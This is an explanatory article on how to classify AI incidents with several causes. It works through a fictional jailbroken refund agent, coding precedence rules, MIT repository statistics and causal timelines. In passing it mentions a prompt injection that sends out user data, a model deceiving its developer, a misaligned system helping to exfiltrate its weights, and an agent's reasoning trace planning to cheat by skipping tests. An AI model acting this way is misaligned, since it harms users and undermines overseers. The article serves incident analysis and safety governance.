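# AI harms with several causes: how to classify them and what a single category hides

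## Harms with several causes and the categories they do not fit

AI incident classification sorts harmful events involving artificial intelligence into categories, usually by cause or by kind of harm. Regulators, companies and the keepers of public databases use it to count incidents, compare them and decide what to prevent first. Classification is easy when a harm has one obvious cause, but often there are several. For example, someone abuses a system, the system complies when it should have refused, and its operator, hurrying because of a competitor, has left a safeguard off. A harm with two or more different kinds of cause is a *compound harm*, and a label such as "misuse" describes only part of it.

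### Incidents, causes and contributing factors

Much of the field uses the definition of an AI incident from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, which *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of at least one AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm may be to people's health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to human rights and certain legally protected rights, or to property, communities or the environment. The OECD uses the word *hazard* when the harm has not happened but plausibly could.

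A single event can involve development, use and malfunction, and the wording does not require the AI system to be the only or main cause of the harm. "Indirectly" also covers cases where several human decisions stand between the system's output and the injury. A harm with several causes will therefore usually count as an AI incident, but the wording leaves open what kind of incident it was.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares other definitions, which set different outer limits on what counts as an incident. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes near harms. The EU's AI Act keeps the phrase "directly or indirectly" but defines only a "serious incident", with outcomes such as death or irreversible disruption of infrastructure. California's law SB 53 includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer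 but nobody has yet been harmed.

The best definitions of *cause* and *contributing factor* come from aviation. The *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2020), published by ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, defines causes as the actions, omissions, events or conditions that led to the accident, alone or in combination. Contributing factors are those whose absence would have made the accident less likely or its consequences milder. Neither term implies fault. The manual's sample list for a landing accident has four entries: poor runway drainage that the airport knew about but had not repaired, a lack of communication between controllers and crew about the state of the runway, a landing speed 16 knots too high, and late use of reverse thrust. Investigators should include both immediate and underlying causes.

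The international federation of pilots' associations, IFALPA, wants to drop the word "cause" from final investigation reports. Its *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023) argues that journalists often read only the paragraph headed "causes" and come away with a few easily avoided errors and someone to blame. This objection is more about how people read the reports than about the concept of a cause, but anyone who publishes incident labels has the same readers.

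A *contributing factor* here is a condition or act that helped bring about a harm or made it worse, whether or not it was the only cause. The OECD reporting form uses the phrase more narrowly, which can confuse anyone comparing records. Perset and colleagues define it there as an AI system that played a supporting or secondary role, such as traffic software that adds to congestion during an emergency response. A broken alarm at the company running the software could not be a "contributing factor" in that sense, because the alarm is not the AI system.

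### Misuse, accident and structure

By 2019, most discussions of AI risk used two categories, misuse and accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) described both in *Thinking About Risks From AI* and proposed a third. *Misuse* risks come from people using AI unethically. The clearest cases involve malice, such as automating phishing with synthetic voices. *Accident* risks come from AI systems behaving in unintended ways. The standard example is a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes.

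Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both headings direct attention to "the last step in a causal chain". At that step a person misused something or a system went wrong, so the remedies people think of are punishment, restrictions and better engineering. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to look further back as well, at the incentives and surroundings in which people build and use the technology. They called this the *structural* perspective and illustrated it with the European railways before the First World War. On one prominent but contested reading of the war's origins, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, even though the trains worked and nobody misused them.

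The misuse, accident and structural perspectives suggest different remedies. The misuse perspective suggests changing a malicious person's motives or access, and the accident perspective suggests a more careful or competent engineer. The structural perspective assumes that in many situations, changing either person would leave the risk about the same. "Thinking About Risks From AI: Accidents, Misuse and Structure" compares this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off.

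Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example of structure acting on an AI system is the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision software. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account, the car detected the woman early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off the emergency brake. The engineers feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

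The official findings came nine months after the essay and only partly matched it. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that Uber's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Volvo, which made the car, had fitted its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank commands from both. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk, assuming ideal sensors, its braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

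The NTSB found that the probable cause was the failure of the operator in the driver's seat to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, along with the impaired pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's thin oversight of testing. It did not list competitors or the chief executive. Still, the engineering reasons explain only why Volvo's automatic emergency braking was off. Uber's own software also ruled out emergency braking once a crash had become unavoidable, so engineering reasons and competitive pressure could both be part of the explanation. The crash was a compound harm either way, though competitive pressure is the suggested cause with the weakest evidence.

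Later authors kept a category beside misuse and accident but changed what goes into it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper with Dafoe among its authors, has four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment (the system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent), mistakes (the system causes harm without knowing) and structural risks. It reserves "structural" for harms that nobody could have prevented just by changing a single person's conduct, a single system's alignment or its safety controls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, has three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic" risks, meaning the effects of widespread deployment, on jobs for example. It discusses pressure to put speed ahead of risk management as an obstacle to managing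 risk, outside these three categories. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) divides structural risk into prior causes in social structures, prior causes in AI systems, and harmful feedback loops. Anyone who finds an incident classified as "structural" or "systemic" therefore has to check which source's definition was used.

Shah and colleagues state that their areas are "not a categorization". The areas can overlap. For example, a misaligned system might get a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up the model. People disagree about whether the accident and misuse headings are worth keeping at all, partly because negligence falls between them. Commenters discussed this gap under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*.

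### The refund agent

The following case is fictional and deliberately simple. An online retailer runs a customer-service agent, an AI system that can look up orders and issue refunds without a person taking each step.

1. A customer jailbreaks the agent, that is, talks it out of its rules.
2. The model behind the agent complies. It pays false refunds and reveals other customers' addresses.
3. Before launch, the retailer's staff had switched off the approval step for large refunds.
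4. The retailer had brought the launch forward by three weeks because a rival had launched.
5. Alerts went to a mailbox that nobody read.

Fact 1 is *misuse*, the deliberate use of an AI system for a harmful or forbidden purpose. Fact 2 is a *malfunction*, because the system behaved in a way its developer or deployer did not intend. The approval step and the mailbox are part of the *deployment context*, meaning the permissions, safeguards, users and supervision around a system in use. The early launch resulted from *competitive pressure*, meaning incentives from rivals or the market that lead an organisation to accept more risk.

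Under the OECD definition, this is an incident, with lost money and exposed addresses as the harms. The evening before the customer's first message, it was only a hazard. A coder (the person or language model that assigns the labels) who looks at the last step could file it under misuse because of the customer or under accident because of the model. On Shah and colleagues' strict reading, it is not structural, because one honest customer would have prevented it. The record then omits the rival's launch, where Zwetsloot and Dafoe would have started.

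### How causes combine

A list of five contributing factors does not yet tell anyone which repair would have worked. That depends on how the factors fitted together.

Some causes produce harm only in combination. The refund losses required both the customer's attempt and a model that would comply. For the large refunds, the missing approval step was also necessary, provided that the person approving would have spotted the fraud. It was not necessary for the harm involving the addresses, because a check on refunds does not protect addresses. One conversation can thus produce two harms with different sets of necessary causes, so it helps to separate the harms before listing their causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes a similar case, a prompt injection in which malicious text on a web page hijacks an agent and makes it send a user's data to a third party. The page is a contextual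 factor, and the agent's poor filtering of its input is a system factor.

Causes can also form a chain, each bringing about the next. In one plausible chain at the retailer, the rival's launch led to the earlier date, the earlier date left the team short of time, and the lack of time led staff to switch off approvals. But each link needs its own evidence. The five facts establish that the launch moved and that staff switched the step off, but not that the first caused the second. Someone may have disabled the step months before for a test and forgotten. Some chains also loop back on themselves. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives the example of power cuts that cause internet outages, which then cause further power cuts.

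The refund case has no clear example of two causes that were each sufficient alone, so suppose that on the same evening a bug in the retailer's website showed the same addresses to any visitor who logged in. Fixing only the jailbreak or only the bug would still have left the addresses exposed. An investigator who asked only whether the addresses would have stayed private without each cause would conclude that neither caused the harm, which is one reason formal tests of causation go beyond that question.

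The hurried launch may have contributed less directly, by raising several risks at once. Losing three weeks need not cause any particular failure, but it can make it more likely that nobody tests the model against jailbreaks, that approvals stay off and that alerts go to the wrong place. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how large-scale failures come about, describes organisational failure similarly: weak permissions widen access, inadequate evaluation misses dangerous behaviour, and incentives favour deployment while questions are still open, though each choice may look reasonable to the people making it.

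A shared background condition, such as a rushed launch, also makes safeguards more likely to be missing together. In a made-up example, one launch in five is rushed. Any given safeguard is missing from half of the rushed launches and a tenth of the others, and the gaps are independent within each group. Each safeguard is then missing from 18 per cent of all launches (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1). Multiplying 18 per cent by 18 per cent would suggest that two particular safeguards are both missing from about 3 per cent of launches. The correct figure is nearly 6 per cent (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.01), because the gaps are concentrated in rushed launches, which make up 86 per cent of launches missing both. A record that lists the two gaps but omits the rush makes the combination look like a coincidence.

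The first false refund would have gone out even if someone had been watching the alerts, but that person could have stopped the later ones. The unread mailbox is therefore a contributing factor under ICAO's definition, which includes anything that made the consequences worse, even if it did not start the harm. How much worse it made them depends on how long the customer took, which the five facts do not include. If the customer finished in two minutes, a member of staff who checked the mailbox every morning would have made no difference.

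## Deciding whether one category is enough

An incident database may allow only one label per incident in its "cause" field, which is called *single-category coding*. In the refund-agent case, the customer's jailbreak points to misuse and the model's compliance points to malfunction, so the coder needs a *precedence rule* for choosing one label when several apply. If nobody has written such a rule, each coder has to invent one.

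### The same 100 incidents under two rules

The rule matters more when more incidents are mixed. In a hypothetical set of 100 incidents, 40 involve only misuse, 25 involve only malfunction and 35 involve both.

| Rule for the 35 mixed incidents | Reported as misuse | Reported as malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse wins | 75 | 25 |
| Malfunction wins | 40 | 60 |

Under one rule, misuse is three times as common as malfunction, and under the other it is a third less common. The incidents are the same, so the change in ranking comes from the rule. Coders working without a rule could get any result in between. If they labeled 10 of the mixed incidents misuse and the other 25 malfunction, the two categories would be tied.

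Misuse ranks first under every possible rule only if incidents with misuse alone outnumber all incidents with any malfunction. If *m* incidents involve only misuse, *f* only malfunction and *b* both, the condition is *m* > *f* + *b*. Here *m* is 40 and *f* + *b* is 25 + 35 = 60, so the ranking depends on the rule. If *m* and *f* stayed the same, misuse would rank first under every rule with up to 14 mixed incidents.

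Keeping the same rule every year makes the figures more comparable, but it can still hide a change. Suppose that next year the mixed incidents rise from 35 to 50 and nothing else changes. Under the "misuse wins" rule, reported misuse rises from 75 to 90 and reported malfunction stays at 25. Malfunctions contributed to 15 more incidents than before, yet their reported share falls from 25 per cent to 22 per cent. Someone reading only the shares would conclude that AI systems were becoming more reliable.

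### The label "Other" in the MIT AI Risk Repository

A database can avoid favouring either cause by putting mixed cases in a *residual category*, a label such as "Other" for cases that fit none of the named categories. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public collection of AI risks that researchers have described, does this for causes. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) drew 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks and classified them in two ways.

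The AI Risk Repository's causal taxonomy has three fields. *Entity* records whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, *intent* records whether the outcome was expected or unexpected, and *timing* records whether the risk occurs before or after deployment. In each field, coders give a risk exactly one value, which is either one of these two options or "Other". They choose "Other" when both options fit, such as when a risk can occur before and after deployment.

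The repository sorts risks by subject into seven domains, such as "Privacy and security" or "Misinformation", which are divided into 24 subdomains. Slattery and colleagues accept that these overlap. For example, disinformation written by AI belongs under both "Misinformation" and "Malicious actors and misuse". The coders still put each risk only in the most relevant category.

Slattery and colleagues found enough detail to code causes for 1,480 of the risks. They coded 21 per cent of these as "Other" for entity and 25 per cent as "Other" for timing. For intent, they coded 35 per cent as intentional and 35 per cent as unintentional, which leaves about 30 per cent as "Other". The shares of "Other" were almost the same in an earlier version of the paper, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), at 20 per cent for entity, 25 per cent for timing and 31 per cent for intent.

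"Other" is a problem because it combines mixed cases with unclear ones. For entity, it covers risks that arise from humans and AI interacting, and also risks whose source did not make clear who or what was responsible. For timing, it covers both "before and after" and "unspecified". The description of intent mentions only unclear cases, but the general coding rule also puts mixed cases there. About 310 risks have "Other" for entity, and the label doesn't show how many of them have several causes. Slattery and colleagues remark that the frameworks rarely discussed interactions explicitly, so unclear cases may well be the majority, but they give no separate count. The shorter definition on the repository's website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, does not mention interaction.

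The two meanings call for different responses from anyone using the data. An unclear case needs more information, while a case with several known causes may already have been thoroughly investigated. In the refund agent case, a coder who knows all the facts can produce the same record as one who knows none of them. Entity is "Other" because a human and an AI system both contributed. Intent could be "Other" because the customer intended the fraud but the retailer did not. Timing is "Other" because staff switched off the approval step before launch and the jailbreak came afterwards.

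The label also affects which remedy people consider. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could use training requirements to address risks attributed to human decisions and technical standards to address risks attributed to AI systems. Both might help with the refund agent, but a regulator who filtered the database by "Human" or by "AI" would never see that case.

Some of the vagueness comes from the sources. The repository's coders classified risks as other people had described them, often in a sentence or two, and deliberately avoided guessing what a source meant. But databases of real incidents now use the same taxonomy.

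### What single labels do to incident statistics

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label reports from the AI Incident Database with the repository's categories. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, it has now classified 1,600 incidents. On the tracker's current charts page, the Initiative describes about half of the incidents as intentionally caused and "Malicious actors" as the largest domain, ahead of "AI system safety, failures, and limitations".

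The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview*, an older page covering roughly 1,200 incidents, gives the most recent exact shares: malicious actors account for 35 per cent of incidents, AI system safety for 22 per cent, and intentional causes for 51 per cent. Malicious actors accounted for 57 per cent of incidents reported in 2025. The tracker's output has appeared in *Time* magazine and the 2026 *World Disasters Report*.

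The shares would be easier to interpret if the labels allowed for overlap. *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (MIT AI Risk Initiative, 2026) reports a test in which each model had to choose one category within each taxonomy. An incident in which a fraudster exploited a weak model therefore counts under "Malicious actors" or "AI system safety", but not both. If the labels are otherwise right, 35 per cent is a minimum for the share of incidents in which malicious actors took part, and 22 per cent is a minimum for the share in which the system's own failings played a part. The true shares could be slightly or much higher, and the difference can't be calculated without knowing how many incidents had more than one cause. The update suggests that future work could score the relevance of every category instead.

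Mixed incidents mostly do not appear under "Other" in the AI Incident Database, as they do in the repository. The database displays an earlier set of these automatic labels for 988 incidents, and "Other" appears only 8 times for entity, 12 times for intent and 8 times for timing. That is about 1 per cent, compared with 20 to 30 per cent in the repository. News reports tend to be more specific than a line in a risk framework, which probably explains part of the gap. The wording of the field may explain more of it, because the database defines entity as whichever one the source presents as the "main cause", and someone asked for the main cause of a mixed incident will usually name one.

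The totals for each field give some evidence of how the mixed incidents were classified. Intent is "Intentional" for 416 incidents, but entity is "Human" for only 281 and "Other" for 8. So at least 127 incidents (416 − 281 − 8) combine an intentional outcome with an AI system as the main cause. A few of these systems may have pursued a harmful goal of their own, but it seems more likely that in most of the 127 a person wanted the harm and the system's output did the damage, as when someone makes a deepfake to defraud a relative. For such a case, the entity field records only the AI system and the intent field records only that the harm was intended, so neither field alone shows that a person used the system to cause it. Similarly, only 283 incidents are in the domain for malicious actors, so at least 133 intentional ones are filed under other domains.

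Competitive pressure is almost absent from the incident counts, although the taxonomy has a subdomain for it, "Competitive dynamics", within "Socioeconomic and environmental harms". The five largest domains hold 948 of the 988 incidents, which leaves about 40 for that domain and "Human-computer interaction" combined. Competitive pressure may be rare in these incidents, or journalists may seldom learn about it. But only the most relevant thing about an incident gets a label, and a rushed launch will rarely be the most relevant thing about a fraud or a crash, even when a report describes it.

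Trends can be distorted in the same way as the invented 100 incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports on its timeline page that the shares of intentional and of human-caused incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell. Deepfake fraud has obviously grown, and the rise is probably real. The fall is harder to interpret. Part of it is arithmetic, since more fraud reduces the share of everything else, and part of it could be incidents in which a system failed to refuse a fraudster but which were labeled only as fraud.

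### 150 failures filed by where they began

Engineers face a similar problem with systems built from several AI components, such as a retriever that finds documents and a generator that writes an answer from them. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, analysed 150 failures of such systems, 97 from open-source projects and 53 from companies. ("Compound" refers to the system's several parts, not to several kinds of cause.) They sorted the failures into five categories: 38 in retrieval, 31 in generation, 29 in tools, 28 in orchestration (the component that coordinates the rest) and 24 in integration (data passing between components). These add up to 150, so each failure has one category. A failure that could fit several is assigned to the one where it began.

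That rule is better than most because it is written down and an engineer can act on it. In one of the company cases, a scheduled job rebuilt a search index with a new model but left the old model handling queries. For nine days, until a user complained, the retriever returned mostly irrelevant documents and the generator wrote fluent answers from them. Filing this under retrieval directs engineers to the component that needs repair.

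But Paul and Nandy also write that generation failures "frequently stem from upstream retrieval degradation". If the starting point decides the category, at least some of the 31 generation failures seem to belong under retrieval. Perhaps the coders looked for the first component that plainly malfunctioned rather than the first thing that changed. Either way, retrieval leads by only 38 to 31, and moving four failures from retrieval to generation would reverse the order.

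Alongside the five categories, Paul and Nandy recorded three patterns that could overlap. In 51 per cent of the failures the output got worse without setting off any alarm, in 34 per cent a failure grew as it passed through other components, and in 22 per cent an output had the correct format but the wrong meaning. At least two of the patterns appeared in 11 per cent of the failures. The second pattern matters most here because, in about 51 of the 150 failures, components other than the one in the category made things worse, and the counts by category leave those components out.

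Misuse is also hard to find in these figures. The study classes "context poisoning via injection" as a retrieval failure, "safety bypass via context manipulation" as a generation failure and "permission escalation via tooling" as a tool failure. Each accounts for six failures, or 4 per cent of the total. All three descriptions suggest an attacker, but there is no category for attacks, so nobody can count them without rereading the reports. Organisational failures, such as too few staff on call, are outside the study's scope. For the refund agent, this scheme would cover the model's compliance but not the unread mailbox or the hurried launch.

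### One cause of death or all of them

None of these AI databases published a full set of multiple labels alongside the single ones, so they cannot show how large the distortion is, but death statistics can. On a death certificate, a doctor lists the chain of conditions that led to the death and any others that contributed. Coders or software then apply international rules to choose one *underlying cause*, the disease or event that started the main process leading to death. Most published mortality figures use only that cause, but the other conditions remain on record.

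*Quantifying cause-related mortality in Australia, incorporating multiple causes* (Bishop, Moreno-Betancur and colleagues, 2022) used the records of 1.77 million deaths between 2006 and 2017. By 2017 the average death record listed 3.4 causes, and fewer than one in five listed only one. From 2015 to 2017, ischaemic heart disease was the underlying cause of 57,685 deaths, but it was mentioned on 106,547 death certificates. Diabetes was the underlying cause of 14,310 deaths and was mentioned on 49,871 certificates. The table gives age-adjusted deaths per 100,000 people, with each cause's rank in brackets.

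| Cause | Underlying cause only | Any mention | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ischaemic heart disease | 73.3 (1st) | 135.8 (1st) | 1.9 |
| Lung cancer | 32.8 (4th) | 35.7 (12th) | 1.1 |
| Diabetes | 18.5 (7th) | 64.4 (7th) | 3.5 |
| Kidney failure | 8.5 (17th) | 73.6 (5th) | 8.7 |
| Hypertension | 2.2 (outside the top 20) | 76.4 (4th) | 35.5 |

Single coding distorts the counts for some conditions much more than others. It barely changes the count for lung cancer, because when someone with lung cancer dies, the cancer is nearly always the underlying cause. Hypertension (high blood pressure) almost disappears, because it usually does its damage by causing a heart attack or stroke, which is then recorded as the underlying cause. In a ranking by underlying cause, hypertension ranks below falls and suicide, although doctors mentioned it on about one death certificate in eight.

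A rushed launch is more like hypertension than lung cancer. It raises the chance of several failures but rarely causes harm by itself, and a more dramatic event comes last in the chain. If the comparison holds, recording only one cause per AI incident will tend to leave out background conditions and keep attacks and malfunctions, and no single adjustment factor for all causes could correct for this.

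A mention on a death certificate does not prove that a condition contributed much to the death, and some conditions listed are consequences of the underlying cause, such as pneumonia in someone already dying of cancer. Bishop and colleagues consider any-mention figures useful for showing how often a disease is involved but misleading as death rates. The true figure for hypertension is somewhere between 2.2 and 76.4.

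American death certificates that list the same two conditions can give different underlying causes. Minhas, Sperling and colleagues (2025), in *Underlying and contributing causes of mortality from CDC WONDER*, found 233,940 certificates from 2011 to 2019 that listed both diabetes and a heart attack. The underlying cause was the heart attack on 54 per cent of them, diabetes on 35 per cent, and something else on the rest. Minhas and colleagues take this as a sign of inconsistent practice, though diabetes could have started the process in one patient and not in another. Differences between places are harder to explain by medicine alone. Cardiovascular disease was the underlying cause on 49 per cent of the certificates that mentioned it in Minnesota and 64 per cent in the District of Columbia. These differences exist despite detailed rules, trained coders and decades of practice, none of which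 AI incident databases have yet.

### Labels that people read as blame

Even a carefully defined single label can mislead readers. The US road-safety agency NHTSA assigns one "critical reason" to each crash it studies in depth, and its *Traffic Safety Facts 2015* (2015) assigned that reason to the driver in 94 per cent of crashes. NHTSA explains that the critical reason is often the last failure in the causal chain and should not be interpreted as the cause of the crash or as an assignment of fault. The figure still became famous as the share of crashes caused by human error, a reading that Vice called wrong.

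The AI researcher David Krueger makes a related complaint in a January 2023 post, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*. The post is about AI causing human extinction, but the argument applies to smaller harms too. Krueger argues that calling a disaster an accident makes it sound unpredictable and excuses the people who built or deployed the technology, when many of them could see the risk and had reasons to play it down. The word "misuse", meanwhile, suggests that somebody set out to do harm and succeeded. Krueger expects most of the danger to come from a third situation, in which fairly ordinary people accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. Krueger later added that the words are tolerable separately and that the objection is to using them as a dichotomy.

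Several people replied that the distinction is sound because it tracks what the developers intended. Rob Bensinger said that when an AI does something very bad, its developers either intended this or did not. In a mixed case, where someone tries to become a dictator with an AI system and loses control of it, Bensinger counted the result as an accident because the person's wishes no longer affect the outcome. This is a "malfunction wins" rule, which would give 40 to 60 for the 100 invented incidents.

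The reason works well for Bensinger's example, where the would-be dictator did not get what they wanted, but less well for the refund agent, where the dishonest customer did. The retailer and the model's developer did not intend the false refunds, so a coder who considers only developers' intentions would file the case as an accident and have nowhere to record that a person committed fraud. A coder who considers the user's intentions would file it as misuse. The two coders agree on the facts but answer different questions, and a field called "cause" doesn't specify whose intentions to consider.

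Steven Byrnes defended a "pretty solid dichotomy" between AI systems that do what their designers specifically intended and systems that do something their designers never wanted. But he agreed with Krueger that accident and misuse are a poor pair of categories. If two countries fight a war with AI systems that obey orders, and everyone dies in the crossfire, nothing malfunctioned and perhaps nobody misused anything. Krueger answered that intentions are also less clear than they look, since it would be odd to say that the designers of those systems intended that outcome. Krueger suggested treating intentions as incomplete specifications.

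Rohin Shah, later the first author of the Google DeepMind paper with four areas of risk, disputed the claim about blame, pointing out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" sounded more as if no particular person or organisation had done wrong. Krueger thought this was a good point, but worried that "accident" leads people to think developers just need to be more careful, when incentives push them to be less careful. Another commenter, zeshen, argued that the categories are still useful because they suggest different remedies. An actor mistaking a real gun for a prop calls for better safety procedures, while a school shooting calls for better laws and security.

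Krueger is right that these two labels cannot cover every case, and the replies do not really dispute this. They are also right that "did the developers intend this?" is a sensible question that usually has one answer, but that answer does not fully describe the causes.

### When one label is the right choice

Much of the work after an incident needs a single answer, such as who should respond first. The retailer's fraud team, security team and model supplier may all have something to fix, but if the case goes to all three with nobody in charge, each may assume that another is handling it. With a single label, the case can go to one responder, who then brings in the others. That label doesn't have to identify the most important cause. If the jailbreak still works, the case should go first to whoever can disable refunds immediately, even if the hurried launch contributed more to the harm.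 The field should have a name such as "first responder" so that nobody later counts its value as a cause.

Single labels also keep statistics simple. The categories add up to the number of incidents and the percentages add up to 100, so a reader can understand a pie chart without a footnote. With multiple labels, the same incident can be counted more than once. In 2017, Australian death records contained 539,841 causes for 160,904 deaths, so adding up the mentions would give more than three times as many deaths as occurred. Analysts can avoid this double counting, but their methods take more explaining. Bishop and colleagues value the underlying cause for a different reason: it gives public health measures a specific target.

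Death statistics also suggest that an incident database can record several causes at first and derive a single category from them later. A death certificate lists all the conditions, and coders derive the underlying cause from that list under a published rule. If someone later finds the underlying cause misleading, as Bishop and colleagues did for hypertension, the full list is still available. If a database stores only the single category, its users have to go back to the original reports to find the other causes.

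A sensible rule for choosing starts with the question that the field has to answer. If the question can have only one answer for each incident, one label is enough. "Which team takes this first?" is such a question, and so, in most cases, is "did the developer intend this outcome?" If the question is what caused the harm, one label is enough only when mixed incidents are too few to change the conclusion that someone wants to draw. There is a cheap way to check:

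1. Take a sample of incidents and mark each as misuse only, malfunction only or both.
2. Count the sample twice, once with every mixed incident under misuse and once with every mixed incident under malfunction.
3. If the conclusion is the same both times, use one label and publish the precedence rule next to the figures. If it changes, let the field hold several labels.

Suppose a sample of 50 incidents has 30 with misuse only, 14 with malfunction only and 6 with both. Misuse leads 36 to 14 if the mixed incidents count as misuse and 30 to 20 if they count as malfunction, although a lead of 30 to 20 in so small a sample could still be chance. If the numbers were instead 20, 18 and 12, misuse would lead 32 to 18 under the first rule but trail 20 to 30 under the second, so the ranking would depend on the convention for labeling mixed incidents. A claim about a trend needs this check for both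 the earlier and the later year, because the share of mixed incidents may have changed. With more than two categories, any two can be compared in the same way, by counting the mixed incidents first as one and then as the other.

Whatever the result, mixed incidents should not share the label "Other" with unclear ones. The refund agent incident needs one label for the team responding right away and several for its causes. A coder can assign the cause labels only after working out what happened and in what order.

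## Reconstructing the event and drawing the causal chain

A coder who starts from a headline will tend to label whatever is most dramatic in it. It is safer to establish what happened first and choose the labels afterwards, which takes five steps:

1. Decide where the incident starts and ends.
2. List the events and decisions with their dates.
3. Attach evidence to each entry.
4. Draw a link wherever one entry helped to bring about another.
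5. Mark every link as documented or inferred.

The finished account is a *causal chain*, which shows how one event or condition led to the next and finally to the harm.

### Where the incident starts and ends

The refund-agent case could start when the agent went live without an approval step, when the customer sent the first message, or when the first false refund went out. The forum post *Hazardous states and accidents* explains that an accident requires both a system in a hazardous state and unfavourable conditions around it, so a system can stay in a hazardous state for a long time before anything happens. By that distinction, the retailer's agent was in a hazardous state from launch, and the incident began when a customer started to exploit it.

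The end of an incident is harder to date, and Sidhu and colleagues list incident boundaries among the field's open problems. The European Commission's reporting template has fields for a start date, an end date and a date of detection, but doesn't formally define them. The "end date" could be the day someone fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Sidhu and colleagues' proposed template uses the day the system returned to normal, and reporters mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. But at the retailer, the customer still has other people's addresses after the repair, so a careful record would have one date for the repair and another for the end of the harm, if it has ended.

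A second customer might use the same jailbreak a week later. Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether a recurring failure is one incident or several. The choice makes little difference to the causal explanation but changes the incident count, so coders should record which convention they use.

The timeline has to begin well before the incident to include the decision to launch early. It has no natural starting point, since the rival had its own reasons for launching when it did. One workable rule is to go back until the evidence runs out or until nobody using the record could change anything earlier. For the retailer, that point is the rival's launch.

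### A dated timeline

Suppose that the retailer's investigators find these records:

| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | A rival launches a similar agent | The rival's press release |
| 4 March | Managers move the launch from 6 April to 16 March because of the rival | Minutes of a meeting |
| 12 March | Staff switch off approval for large refunds | Configuration log, with no reason given |
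| About 10–16 March | Staff direct alerts to a mailbox that nobody reads | Alert settings; date estimated |
| 16 March | The agent goes live | Release log |
| 24 March, 21:40 | The customer sends the first jailbreak message | Chat log |
| 24 March, 21:52 | The agent pays the first false refund | Payment records |
| 24 March, 21:58 | The first alert reaches the mailbox | Mail server log |
| 24 March, 22:15 | The agent reveals the first address | Chat log |
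| 25 March, 02:10 | The agent pays the last false refund | Payment records |
| 27 March | An accountant notices the refunds, and staff disable the refund tool | Email and configuration log |

The refunds continued for more than four hours after the first alert, so someone on duty to read the mailbox that night could have stopped most of them. Someone who read it every morning would have discovered the fraud two days earlier but would not have prevented any of the refunds.

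The date of detection is useful for a similar reason. Here the automated alert worked, but a person still found the problem by another route. People often detect incidents themselves. Sidhu and colleagues cite Yan and colleagues (2025), who found that humans, rather than automated monitors, had reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents they studied in generative AI cloud services.

A timeline can also rule out causes. If the configuration log had recorded that staff switched off the approval step on 20 February, before the rival's launch, the launch could not have been their reason.

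### What evidence each kind of cause needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* matches types of evidence to three groups of factors: system factors (how developers built the agent), contextual factors (the task, tools and information it had in use) and cognitive errors (how it handled them). A shortened version of its table, with the refund agent added, looks like this:

| Evidence | Factors it can reveal | Use in the refund-agent case |
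|---|---|---|
| System prompts, system documents and change logs; logs and code of the software around the model | System | Finding out whether a recent change weakened the agent's rules |
| Users' messages and outside information, such as web pages | Contextual | Reading the jailbreak itself |
| Tool records: versions, permissions, state and errors | Contextual | Checking what the refund tool allowed without approval |
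| The model's reasoning traces, responses and actions, with timestamps | All three | Seeing whether the model treated the request as legitimate |
| Exact model version and settings; access to the model | All three, mainly by rerunning the incident | Testing whether the same messages work again |

A reasoning trace is the text that some models produce while working towards an answer. In one evaluation of an OpenAI agent, the trace contained a plan to cheat by skipping tests. But the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action, so it supports a link in the causal chain without proving it.

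The table was designed for agents and has no row for the organisation around them. Logs of the model's activity would not show that managers moved the launch. Sidhu and colleagues fill much of this gap by listing organisational records worth keeping, including changes to safeguards, oversight structures, and how staff approve or escalate decisions. The retailer's minutes and configuration log are evidence of this kind.

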